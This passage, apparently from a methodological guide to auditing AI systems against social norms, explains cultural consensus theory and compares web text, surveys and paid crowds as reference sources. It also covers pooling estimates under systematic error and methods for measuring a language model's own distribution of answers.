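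The same study gives an example of a distorted norm. Respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys, and the average was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. After the researchers removed the responses that had failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. Some of the removed ratings may have been sincere, since people who use AI for surveys probably see less wrong with it. Even so, an auditor relying on the raw MTurk data would have reported a public far more tolerant of the practice than the in-person respondents were.

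Social Chemistry 101 and NormBank were both collected on MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. They were collected before or around the release of ChatGPT, so AI-written answers are a much smaller concern for them than for data crowdsourced today.

Chatbot use is a bigger problem when people have to write their answers. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with such a question, although copying alone doesn't prove that they used a chatbot. Multiple-choice items give people less reason to seek help, so an auditor should prefer them for the reference. The auditor should also add a short written question and other tests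 to catch agents, and change the tests from one audit to the next. Publishing the shares with and without the flagged answers lets readers see how much the result depends on those answers.

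## Testing whether there is a consensus

In the invented town, 60% of residents say that a guest should take off their shoes. The other 40% may not know the town's custom very well, or they may belong to a community with the opposite custom. The auditor can distinguish these cases by asking residents many different questions, because people who share a standard agree with each other in a recognisable pattern. Asking more residents the same question would not help, because the share could be 60% in either case.

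In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed a test for that pattern, known as cultural consensus theory. They designed it for anthropologists, who often know neither the right answers to their own questions nor which informants to trust. From a single table of answers, the method estimates both the *answer key*, which is the group's answer to each question, and each person's *competence*, which is the probability that they know the group's answer to a question.

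### Measuring competence without an answer key

The theory makes three assumptions:

1. Each question has one answer that holds for the whole group.
2. People answer independently, so two people's answers resemble each other only because both people know something about the key.
3. All questions are equally difficult, so a person's competence is the same on every question.

People who don't know an answer guess, picking each of the $L$ options equally often. A person with competence $D_i$ therefore gives the group's answer with probability $D_i + (1-D_i)/L$. Two people match if both know the answer, if one knows it and the other guesses it, or if both guess and happen to pick the same option. Adding up these cases gives

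$$P(\text{match}) = D_iD_j + \frac{1-D_iD_j}{L}.$$

The auditor can observe the proportion of questions on which the two people match, $M_{ij}$. Putting it in place of the probability and rearranging gives an estimate of the product of their competences:

$$D_iD_j \approx \frac{L\,M_{ij}-1}{L-1}$$

In the paper's example, two students gave the same answer to 27 of 40 true-false questions, a proportion of 0.675. Two people who guessed every time would match on about half of the questions, and the formula corrects for this. With two possible answers ($L = 2$), the corrected value is $2 \times 0.675 - 1 = 0.35$.

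A corrected match of 0.35 isn't enough to determine the two students' competences, since 0.5 and 0.7 would produce it, and so would 0.35 and 1. Adding a third student makes it possible to solve for all three. This student's corrected matches with the first and second were 0.25 and 0.70, so the first student's competence is $\sqrt{0.35 \times 0.25 / 0.70} \approx 0.35$, the second's is 0.99 and the third's is 0.71. With more people there are more equations than unknowns (41 people make 820 pairs), and no set of competences satisfies them all exactly. Romney and colleagues therefore use factor analysis to find the competences whose products come closest to all the corrected matches.

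Adding a fourth student to these three gave the following estimates. The last column corrects each student's real score for guessing.

| Student | Competence from matches | Competence from real score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Third | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Fourth | 0.12 | 0.25 |

### Recovering the answers

Once the competences are known, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that each possible answer is the group's. Take a true-false question and two people with competences of 0.8 and 0.2, who will be right with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Before they answer, "true" and "false" are equally likely to be correct. If both say "true", the probability of that happening is $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ when "true" is correct and $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$ when it is not. The probability that "true" is correct is then

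$$\frac{0.54}{0.54+0.04} = 0.931.$$

If the less competent person says "false" instead, the probability only falls to 0.857. In general, the vote of a person with competence $D$ on a true-false question has a weight of $\ln\frac{1+D}{1-D}$, which is about 2.2 for the more competent person and 0.4 for the less competent one. It would take six people like the less competent one to outvote the more competent one.

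Romney and colleagues tested the method on 40 true-false general knowledge questions whose answers they knew, which they gave to 41 students at the University of California, Irvine. Competences estimated only from matches between the students' answers correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from their real scores. The recovered answer key was wrong on one question, because most of the students wrongly believed that an actor called Burton had played Spartacus.

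The method also got 37 of the 40 questions right using only the four students in the table, two of whom knew very little. All three errors were on questions where the students had split two against two.

If the assumptions hold, the model also shows how many people are needed. The table gives the minimum for true-false questions at two standards of certainty.

| Average competence | To settle 95% of questions with 99% confidence | To settle 99% of questions with 99.9% confidence |
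|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | well over 30 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 16 |

Samples this small are enough only for estimating the answer key. Nine competent residents may be enough to establish that the town's answer is "yes", but they are too few to estimate whether 60% or 90% of residents would give it, because a share based on nine answers has a margin of error of up to 33 percentage points.

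### The eigenvalue test

An answer key is meaningful only if the group shares one. If it does, the entry for each pair of people in the table of corrected matches is the product of their competences plus sampling noise, so a single factor should account for almost all of the pattern. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern it accounts for. By the usual rule of thumb, the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second, and nobody's competence should be negative. Romney and colleagues also doubt that the model applies when average competence is below about 0.5.

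For the 41 students, the first five eigenvalues were 13.95, 2.71, 2.28, 2.06 and 1.96. The first is about five times the second, and the rest decline slowly, as eigenvalues produced by noise do.

Weller asked women in a Guatemalan town to classify 27 diseases as contagious or not, and as needing "hot" or "cold" medicine. Their answers on contagion showed a consensus. The first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%, and average competence was 0.82. There was no consensus on hot and cold medicine, where the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 women had negative values on the first factor. Romney and colleagues concluded that these women did not share a coherent version of the hot-cold distinction, although many writers had described it as a shared belief in Latin America.

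The check for negative competences matters as much as the eigenvalue ratio. Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, applied the test to 19 US Senate votes on issues that mattered to trade unions. The first eigenvalue was 25 times the second, which, taken alone, would have indicated a strong consensus. But more than half of the senators had negative competences. When two parties vote in opposite ways, one factor describes both of them, with positive values for one party and negative values for the other.

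People who tend to say "yes" to any question can also make a consensus look stronger than it is, because their answers match even if they know nothing about the topic. Romney and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with covariances, which this habit doesn't affect. The auditor can also word the questions so that the strict answer is "yes" for half of them and "no" for the rest.

### Objections to the test

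The threshold of three is a convention, and researchers have not applied it consistently. *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* (Aunger, 1999) cites studies that claimed a consensus with a ratio of about 2.5. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes instead measuring how much better the answer key and competences predict people's answers than guessing does. For example, if guessing gets 50% of the answers wrong and the model gets 20% wrong, the model has removed 60% of the errors. This figure is easier to explain to nonspecialists than a ratio of eigenvalues, but researchers still have to decide how large it should be.

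Aunger's main objection is that the result depends on who is in the sample. He had asked 450 people in the Ituri Forest, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which foods they avoided. When he reran the analysis on different subsets of the data, he got significantly different answer keys. Random samples from a single ethnic group produced keys that varied almost as much as those from different ethnic groups. Aunger admits that he broke some unwritten rules of the method, for instance by recoding answers in several ways. Even so, an auditor can easily run the same check by drawing random halves of the respondents many times and counting how often each answer in the key changes, to identify items with no settled answer.

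He also argues that agreement doesn't prove that people learned a rule from each other. In a study he cites, Americans sorted foods into "hot" and "cold" as consistently as people whose culture has an explicit system for doing so. The Americans were probably thinking of spiciness and serving temperature. Passing the test therefore shows that residents give similar answers, but not that they would disapprove of anyone who broke the rule. To learn that, the auditor has to ask about normative expectations, which are part of Bicchieri's definition of a social norm.

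### More than one consensus

When the test fails, the eigenvalues don't show whether every respondent has a private opinion or several groups each have their own consensus. Mueller and Veinott instead fit models with one group, two groups and so on, and keep the one that best explains the answers after a penalty for each extra group. This method found four groups in the Senate votes. Although the model had no information about party, only one group mixed Democrats and Republicans, and that group contained a single Republican.

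They also reanalysed the Guatemalan answers on hot and cold medicine and found two groups of women. The groups largely agreed on 13 diseases. On the other 14, one group tended to prescribe hot medicine for contagious diseases and cold for the rest, and the other group did the reverse. The answers may have seemed to show no shared belief because the two groups followed opposite rules. The result would need checking with new respondents, because there were only 23 women and the researchers found the pattern after the model had formed the groups.

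Later models allow for several answer keys. In Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder's *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (2014), each respondent belongs to one of $V$ groups, each with its own answer key. The model also estimates how difficult each question is and whether a respondent tends to use the top, the bottom or the extremes of the scale. The researcher fits the model with one group, then two, and so on, simulates 500 sets of answers from each version, and chooses the smallest $V$ whose simulated eigenvalues resemble the real ones. This is a better test than a fixed ratio because it shows what the eigenvalues should look like for that number of people and questions. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) does the same for ordered options such as "agree" and "strongly agree". The R package CCTpack, described in Anders, Alario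 and Batchelder's *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups*, implements such models.

Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder warn that eigenvalues can miss a second consensus if its answer key is very similar to the first one's or if few people hold it. This is likely in an audit of manners. Newcomers and long-standing residents may agree on 35 of 40 questions and differ sharply on the other five, and the town as a whole would still pass the test. The auditor should therefore compare the answers of known groups item by item, even if the town passes.

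*Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2024) used a version that estimates the number of groups from the data. The data came from a September 2021 survey in which 2,105 US adults answered 62 questions about AI, such as how worrying its effects on jobs were and whether particular uses were responsible. The analysis identified four consensuses, held by 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. The smallest group was more positive than the others throughout, and the group of 218 was more negative. Groups like these are hard to tell apart from people who tend to tick higher or lower numbers whatever the question, although the model includes a term for that habit. A single national average would mostly have reflected the largest group, which made up 58% of the sample.

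An earlier model, presented in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023), can also predict a group's consensus on something nobody was asked about. It does this by connecting each group's key to the numerical representations that a neural network has learned for words, sentences or images. This would save a council money, but it raises the circularity problem again, because the predictions come partly from another model.

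### Language models that agree with each other too much

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used the theory to compare language models with people. They took ten countries and 12 subjects from the World Values Survey and asked ten models, all now old, how someone from each country would answer. Six versions of the prompt gave 60 sets of model answers per country. (For rating scales they used correlations between respondents instead of matches. Weller (2007), in *Cultural consensus theory*, describes an informal version of the method that makes fewer assumptions than the original model.)

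They derived one consensus from the people and another from the models, and compared them in two ways. The first measure is the share of questions on which the two consensus answers matched after rounding. The second is the share of variance explained by the models' first factor minus the share explained by the people's. A positive difference means the models agreed with each other more than people did. The table gives averages over five countries with little ethnic diversity, such as Japan and Greece, and five with more, such as Peru and the United States.

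| Subject | Countries | Same consensus answer | Difference in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Less diverse | 0.88 | +0.121 |
| | More diverse | 0.80 | +0.228 |
| Religion | Less diverse | 0.80 | +0.176 |
| | More diverse | 1.00 | +0.167 |
| Well-being | Less diverse | 0.36 | −0.305 |
| | More diverse | 0.44 | −0.031 |

On corruption and religion, the models usually gave the human consensus answer but exaggerated how widely people share it. In the more diverse countries, they matched every consensus answer on religion, so an audit that compared only the answers would have found nothing wrong. On well-being, they mostly missed the human consensus answer and agreed with each other less than people did.

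The prompts probably account for some of the exaggerated agreement. The people gave their own answers, while most of the prompts asked the models what "someone from" the country would say, at a setting that minimises randomness. Asking 60 times for a typical answer should produce less variety than asking 60 people for their own. The 60 sets were also not independent, since each model supplied six.

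The well-being result is weak for a different reason, which is that its subject is poorly suited to consensus analysis. The questions asked how often the respondent's family had gone without food, medicine or shelter in the past year. People in a population can have similar experiences of hunger, but they have no shared norm about the right answer.

Pothugunta and Lalor take the absolute value of each person's loading on the first factor, which removes the negative values that exposed the split in the Senate. They also list only five questions each for corruption and well-being. Correlations based on five questions allow at most four factors, so the first must explain at least a quarter of the variance even if everyone answers at random. An auditor should keep the signs of the loadings and use several dozen questions.

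### Answer key or distribution

Cultural consensus theory produces one answer per item, while a reference distribution records the share of people who gave each answer. Both can be called "the consensus", so they are easy to confuse. On the shoes question, the theory's answer is "yes", and it treats the 40% who said "no" as people who didn't know the town's answer and guessed wrong. That is reasonable if the question was about what the local custom is, but if it was about what guests *should* do, the theory wrongly counts people who disagree as people who don't know the answer.

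An answer key can be written as a distribution that gives one answer a share of 100%, so the same formulas work with either reference. But the results can be very different, and the choice matters most where the consensus is weakest. For shoes, measuring against the key instead of the residents' distribution makes the assistant look slightly too lenient instead of much too strict, as the £1 matching bonus did. For the rule against reading a host's letters, which perhaps 98% of residents accept, the two references are only two points apart.

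The answer key is the better standard when a user needs to know what the custom is. If the custom in the town is to take off your shoes and a newcomer asks about it, an assistant that matched the residents' distribution would give the wrong answer two times in five. The distribution is the better standard when the system describes the residents' opinions or speaks for them, such as by playing one of them in a story or answering a survey in their place. It is also the right default for measuring average bias, because a system that left out every minority view would score perfectly against an answer key.

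The consensus test is still useful to an auditor who chooses the distribution as the reference. If the data pass, the auditor has grounds to describe the shares as the norms of one community and can report the key alongside them. The shares should be plain or survey-weighted. Weighting people by competence, as Pothugunta and Lalor do to obtain their consensus answers, gives more influence to those who agree with the majority. If the 60% who say "yes" have an average competence of 0.8 and the 40% who say "no" average 0.4, the weighted share of "yes" rises from 60% to 75%.

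On some questions, the residents may agree on a range of answers but not on an exact one. For example, they may agree that a dinner guest can be between 5 and 15 minutes late. Kloft's *The interval truth model* (2024) represents the consensus as such a range.

### What to do when the test fails

The test needs many questions that the same people have all answered. Web text seldom provides this, and neither do crowdsourcing designs that give each person a different small set of items. If each person rates 50 scenarios chosen at random from 555, two people will have only four or five in common on average. An auditor who plans to run the test should include perhaps 40 items that everyone answers.

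If those answers show two or more groups, it is usually best to split the population and give each group its own reference. Suppose 90% of long-standing residents and 30% of newcomers say "yes" to shoes, and each group is half of the town. The average is still 60%, but the assistant matches the long-standing residents exactly and is 60 points too strict for the newcomers. Groups that the auditor named in advance, such as newcomers, are easier to defend than groups that a model found. If a model found the groups, the auditor should form them using half of the items and check that they also differ on the other half. Each group then has to pass the test. Romney and colleagues tried keeping only the 12 Guatemalan women with positive values on hot and cold medicine, but the group still failed the test.

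If no groups emerge, the auditor can keep the full distribution. It is still an accurate record of what residents think, and a system's answers can still differ from it. The report should call it "residents' answers" and avoid the words "norm" and "consensus". It should also leave out the answer key, because the key would present a narrow majority as a rule.

It makes sense to drop an item that is faulty, for example because residents understood it differently or because it concerns a personal experience. The test evaluates the whole list, so it can't identify such items directly, but the share of residents giving each answer can help. If all questions were equally difficult, as the theory assumes, the majority on each yes-or-no question would be about $(1+\bar D)/2$, where $\bar D$ is the average competence. With an average competence of 0.7 that is 85%, so an item that splits 60 to 40 may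 be faulty. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that the method works even with fairly large differences in difficulty, but they advise against relying on the result for any single item.

A 60 to 40 split may also reflect real disagreement about a clear question. Removing every such item would leave only rules that nearly everyone accepts, and most systems will do well on those. The auditor should therefore write down the criteria for dropping items before seeing the system's answers, and publish the dropped items with the share of respondents who gave each answer.

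## Comparing the three sources and choosing among them

| | Web text | Statistics and surveys | Paid crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of norm | What writers mention, recommend or complain about | Behaviour (statistics) or stated approval (surveys) | Whatever the question asks about, including expectations |
| Items | Most subjects, but few norms that are too obvious to mention | A fixed list with few everyday manners | Any item the auditor writes |
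| Groups | People who post, often of unknown background | The whole population, but few people from small groups | Platform members who fit the quotas |
| Cost | Low, apart from labelling by hand | Usually free to download, expensive to commission | Rises with every item and rater |
| Speed of update | Continuous | Monthly or yearly for US labour data, five to ten years for values surveys | Days or weeks |
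| Sampling error | Tiny for common subjects, large for rare ones | A few points nationally, much more for small groups | About 10 points with 100 raters |
| Systematic error | Reporting bias, filters, machine-written text | Non-response, socially acceptable answers | Self-selected, careless or automated raters |
| Independence from training data | Low | Low once published | High until published |
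| Can another team rebuild it? | Yes, with the same crawl, filters and word lists | Yes, with the same version of the file | Only roughly, because the raters will differ |

Official statistics are the obvious first choice for occupations, but they have gaps. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated images, lists 11 occupations for which the image generator Midjourney drew a woman when the prompt didn't specify a gender. The 2025 US figures gave women's share for only eight of them.

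For everyday manners, the Global Study of Everyday Norms is now an alternative to using web text or recruiting a new crowd of raters. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*). Most of the raters were university students. In 54 societies, the students' average ratings correlated at 0.98 with those of the full sample, but this is weak evidence that students rate as other people do, because students make up most of the full sample.

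An auditor should not ask a language model to fill in missing societies. Eriksson and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, predict each society's average ratings. The predictions varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. For a typical scenario, the correlation between predicted and real ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. Newer models may do better, but the auditor would need human data to check.

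### How well the sources agree

Bommasani and Liang compared a text-based measure with US labour statistics for 104 occupations. The measure uses *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program learns for each word so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. It scores an occupation by how close its numbers are to those of female and male words.

Between 1900 and 2000, the average gender bias in each decade's text had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the labour statistics. Across the 104 occupations in recent data, the correlation was only 0.42. The results for race were similar, at 0.84 and 0.37. The correlation over time is less useful to an auditor because it rests on one data point per decade, and any two series that drift in the same direction for a century will correlate strongly. An audit compares items at a single date, so 0.42 is the relevant figure, which means the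 text often puts occupations in the wrong order.

The method of scoring the text also matters. Six earlier measures gave correlations between 0.05 and 0.63 across the same recent occupations. Bommasani and Liang's measure ranked first of the seven over time but fourth across occupations. A good result therefore supports only the method that produced it, and an auditor who changes the method has to test the new one.

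The subject can matter even more than the method. *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) surveyed 247 people on MTurk about 57 identities, such as "judge", "teenager" and "thug". The questions covered 17 dimensions, including gender, race, age and how good or bad such people are. The correlation between text and survey averaged 0.32 across many combinations of text, word list and formula, with three older datasets included. Text matched beliefs about gender well and beliefs about race poorly. It also ranked extreme beliefs almost perfectly but was much less reliable for those in the middle.

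Web text captures gender well, even though reporting bias makes it weakest where everyone agrees, because "mother" appears near "she" without anyone needing to state that mothers are women. Most norms about manners don't produce such regular word pairings, so success with gender is a poor guide to how well text will capture them.

In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, Mackey and colleagues (2021) found a stronger correlation. They took 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations, removed names and pronouns, and trained a program to tell women's biographies from men's. The program's weight for each word correlated at 0.68 with people's ratings of how feminine or masculine the word is. When they left out words tied to particular occupations, the correlation averaged 0.58. The paper calls the ratings crowdsourced in one place, but explains elsewhere that they came from undergraduates at US universities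 and were published in 2004. The study is evidence that text shows which words people consider feminine, but it doesn't show how many people think so, because neither the weights nor the ratings, which run from 1 to 5, are shares of people.

Old ratings also affect studies that compare people's beliefs with labour statistics. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) found that models matched people's beliefs about occupations more closely than they matched labour statistics, and Chen and colleagues found the same two years later. Both studies used ratings that Kennison and Trofe published in 2003, so neither shows what people believe today.

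Chen and colleagues also had to turn ratings from 1 to 7 into percentages. Their formula converts a rating of 6 to 83% of workers being men, although a person who picks 6 may have no percentage in mind. The conversion keeps the occupations in the same order, so it doesn't affect their rank correlations, but it does affect the average bias measured against the ratings.

### Gender and age in online images

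Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, measured the same categories in several sources. They collected the top 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 categories of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and paid crowd workers to classify the faces by gender. They also scored each category using word embeddings of Google News text. On their scale, −1 is entirely female and +1 is entirely male. The averages below are for the 685 occupations that they could match to official figures.

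| Source | Average score | Equivalent male share |
|---|---|---|
| Google News text | 0.00 | 50% |
| US labour statistics, 2019 | 0.08 | 54% |
| Google Images | 0.15 | 57.5% |

At face value, these figures mean that the choice of source could reverse the result of an audit. A system that described 52% of the workers as men would overstate the share of men by 2 percentage points relative to the text, but understate it by 2 points relative to the labour statistics and by 5.5 points relative to the images.

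The 50% figure for text is the least trustworthy of the three. Guilbeault and colleagues rescaled the text scores so that the most female category is at −1 and the most male at +1. A score of zero is therefore halfway between two extreme words, and that midpoint need not correspond to an even split between men and women. They report that their conclusions hold under other scalings, but an auditor would still need actual shares of men and women for a reference.

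They also asked 2,500 people on MTurk which gender they most expected in each category. Across 2,986 categories, the crowd's average was 0.084 more male than the text average and 0.025 less male than the image average.

A later study, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from five platforms, as well as nine language models. Crowd workers judged women in Google Images to be younger than men on average. Workers might misjudge women's ages, so the researchers also used photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public. Among these celebrities, the women were 6.5 years younger than the men on the film site IMDb, 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia and 5.4 years younger in Google Images.

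The US workforce shows no such systematic gap. The researchers matched 867 categories to census occupations, but no census table gives age by gender for each occupation, so they compared five broad industries instead. The correlation between the images and the census was 0.13. The published confidence interval, from 0.11 to 0.15, looks too narrow, because the census data include at most 50 separate figures (two genders in five industries over five years).

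The reversals in direction are more informative than the correlation. Women in sales were older than men in every census year examined, but in the images the men were older. The same reversal occurred in production and services. An auditor who used images as a stand-in for the workforce would have gotten the direction of the age gap wrong in all three industries.

Using online images as the reference could hide a real bias. The researchers had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names in 54 occupations. For the same occupation, the résumés implied that the women were 1.6 years younger than the men. Compared with online images, that gap would look normal or even small, although, judging by the census, there should be hardly any gap.

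### Why precision is a bad guide to pooling

When sources disagree, auditors may be tempted to combine them and give the most precise one the most weight. Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of a country's adults think a dinner guest should bring a gift.

| Source | Share saying "yes" | Standard error | Assumed systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (90,000 passages) | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
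| Survey (525 people) | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Crowd (114 people) | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The usual formula for pooling weights each estimate $x_i$ by the inverse of its variance $v_i$:

$$\hat r = \frac{\sum_i x_i / v_i}{\sum_i 1 / v_i}$$

If $v_i$ is just the squared standard error, web text gets 99.7% of the weight, leaving 0.3% for the survey and the crowd combined, and the pooled share is 0.90 with a standard error of 0.001. But the standard error only describes how much the result would change with another sample of passages from the same writers, and doesn't include systematic errors such as reporting bias.

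One remedy is to add a systematic error $b_i$ to each variance, so that $v_i = \mathrm{se}_i^2 + b_i^2$. With the values in the last column, the survey gets 82% of the weight, the crowd 13% and web text 5%. The pooled share becomes

$$\hat r = \frac{0.90 \times 44.4 + 0.70 \times 769.2 + 0.76 \times 125}{44.4 + 769.2 + 125} \approx 0.72,$$

with a standard error of about 0.03.

This result depends heavily on the assumed errors. If the auditor assumed a systematic error of 0.05 for web text instead of 0.15, the pooled share would be 0.77. The auditor therefore has to justify each assumed error, publish it and show how the result changes under other plausible values. The best way to justify an assumed error is to compare the source with a second, trustworthy one on items that both cover. For example, Bommasani and Liang's word lists differed from human readers by about 15 points per profession,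 which would make 0.05 hard to defend for a similar method.

The formula also treats the errors as independent and equally likely to go in either direction. If web text is known to overstate a norm, correcting the estimate is better than giving it less weight. Pooling makes sense only if all the sources measure the same kind of norm. Averaging the share of guests who bring gifts with the share of people who think guests should bring them would not estimate either share.

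Large samples have misled people in practice. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys with official records of how many US adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine (*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, 2021).

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
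| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

An error of 17 points is typical of a random sample of only about nine people, since $\sqrt{0.25/9} \approx 0.17$. The Census Bureau ran the Household Pulse and weighted the answers by education and race, so neither an official source nor careful weighting guarantees accuracy. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was off by 37% on average, and one with 2,700 by 14%.

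Bradley and colleagues explain such errors with an exact formula:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here $N$ is the size of the population, $n$ is the number of responses, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. With about 255 million US adults and 250,000 responses, a correlation of only about 0.01 would produce the 17-point error. Web text has the same weakness because of reporting bias.

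### A procedure for choosing

An auditor can make the choice in five steps, all but the last of them before seeing the system's answers.

1. Match the source to the kind of norm. Official statistics are the first choice for behaviour they cover, and attitude surveys for approval. A crowd is the best source for what people expect of each other, and for items that no survey covers. Web text is most useful for past dates when nobody ran a survey, and as a check on the other two.
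2. Rule out any source that covers the wrong population or date, or that has too few answers per item.
3. Validate the source on items that a second, more trustworthy source also covers. Do this separately for each subject, and include items on which people are divided, because extreme items make text look better than it is. Compare the actual shares as well as their order.
4. Name one main reference and list every other defensible one. A reference is defensible if it measures the right kind of norm in the right population and has passed validation.
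5. Report the bias under each reference on the list, with its uncertainty.

The validation study can be fairly small. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) checked a text-based measure against ratings from 398 people on MTurk, who placed 59 everyday items such as steak on scales for gender, race and class. An audit should use questions whose answers convert directly into shares.

If the bias has the same sign under every defensible reference, the auditor can state the direction without qualification and give the size as a range. For instance, Chen and colleagues found that all ten models wrote about too few men, whether the reference was labour statistics or human ratings. If the sign changes, the finding depends on the reference, and the auditor has to say so wherever the result appears.

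Suppose a system says "yes" to the question about gifts 80% of the time. It is 10 points too lenient against web text, 10 points too strict against the survey and 4 points too strict against the crowd. Comparing it only with the pooled share of 0.72 would make it 8 points too strict and hide the disagreement among the sources. The auditor should write that the system is stricter than the survey respondents but more lenient than people who write about gifts online. The crowd result has a standard error of 4 points, so it doesn't establish a direction.

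If web text had failed validation, it would have been excluded, and the sign of the average bias would no longer change between sources. Excluding it is legitimate only if the auditor did so before seeing the system's answers.

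## Obtaining the system's own distribution of answers

To estimate the assistant's distribution of answers, the auditors in the invented town asked it about shoes a hundred times and counted 90 yeses. With a language model, they could also have read off the probability of each answer or asked the model to state percentages. These methods can give very different distributions for the same model and question, so the choice of method affects the measured bias.

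### Three methods

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token before picking one. If a prompt offers "A. Yes" and "B. No" and asks for a letter, the auditor can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" and divide each by their sum. Developers usually supply these probabilities as logarithms, called *log-probabilities*. One request gives the whole distribution for that wording, without sampling error, but only if the developer releases the probabilities.

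Asking the system each question many times and counting its answers requires only ordinary access. This method also works for free text, image generators and search engines. However, it takes many requests. An audit with 40 items and 100 answers per item needs 4,000.

The last method is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option. This takes one request per wording and works with any chat model.

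If a model answers immediately with a single letter, the first two methods agree in the long run, provided that the *temperature* is 1. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model picks a token:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the assistant gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1. At 0.7 the probability is 0.96, and at 0 the assistant always answers "yes". The signed difference from the residents' 0.6 is then +0.30, +0.36 or +0.40, depending only on the temperature. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reviews survey-style studies that used temperatures from 0 to 1, most often 0.7. An audit should use the temperature that the system's users get.

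### Closed models that reason first

Many leading models now reason before they answer, and their developers restrict what outsiders can see or set. OpenAI's API rejects requests for log-probabilities from reasoning models, according to an error message quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. For some models in the GPT-5 series, OpenAI provides them only when reasoning is switched off. Most of its reasoning models also reject a temperature setting, according to NVIDIA's *openai reasoning* documentation. These rules differ between models and change often, so the auditor has to check them for each system.

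Switching off the reasoning to obtain log-probabilities would mean auditing a different system from the one people use. Even if a developer released the probabilities after the reasoning, one reading would not be enough. The probability of answer $a$ is an average over all the lines of reasoning $z$ that the model might produce:

$$P(a) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(a \mid z)$$

Once a model has concluded, in one run of reasoning, that guests should take off their shoes, the probability of "yes" will be close to 1, so reading that probability gives little more information than sampling one answer. For closed models that reason before answering, the only practical way to measure the distribution of answers is therefore to ask the question repeatedly. Auditors who can wait may pay less. In November 2026, OpenAI offered 30% off its standard rates for answers within two hours and 40% off for answers within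 eight.

### Stated percentages and actual answers

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the methods on five models, all now old. It asked the models to reproduce the opinions of groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a particular country. The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books.

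They counted answers in an unusual way, asking for 30 in one reply, as a string of letters, whereas an auditor would send 30 separate requests. The table gives the average error as the total variation distance, which is half the $\ell_1$ distance.

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 letters in one reply | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
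| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The log-probabilities did worse than spreading the answers evenly over the options, which uses no information and would have given an error of 0.363. They put nearly all the weight on one or two options. When the researchers told a model exactly how biased a coin was and asked it to simulate a flip, the log-probabilities of heads and tails were again far from the stated odds, while the percentages and the strings of letters were much closer.

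The strings' errors were 9% to 44% larger than those of the stated percentages, a difference Meister and colleagues call the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Part of the gap arises because the strings are short. Even 30 random draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. If the errors combine as independent errors do, the strings' short length explains most of GPT-3.5's gap but less than a third of Claude Opus's.

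Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) show in *Speak vs. Know* that the methods can also differ on which answer is the most common. They asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical person from each of 66 countries and territories. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest log-probability.

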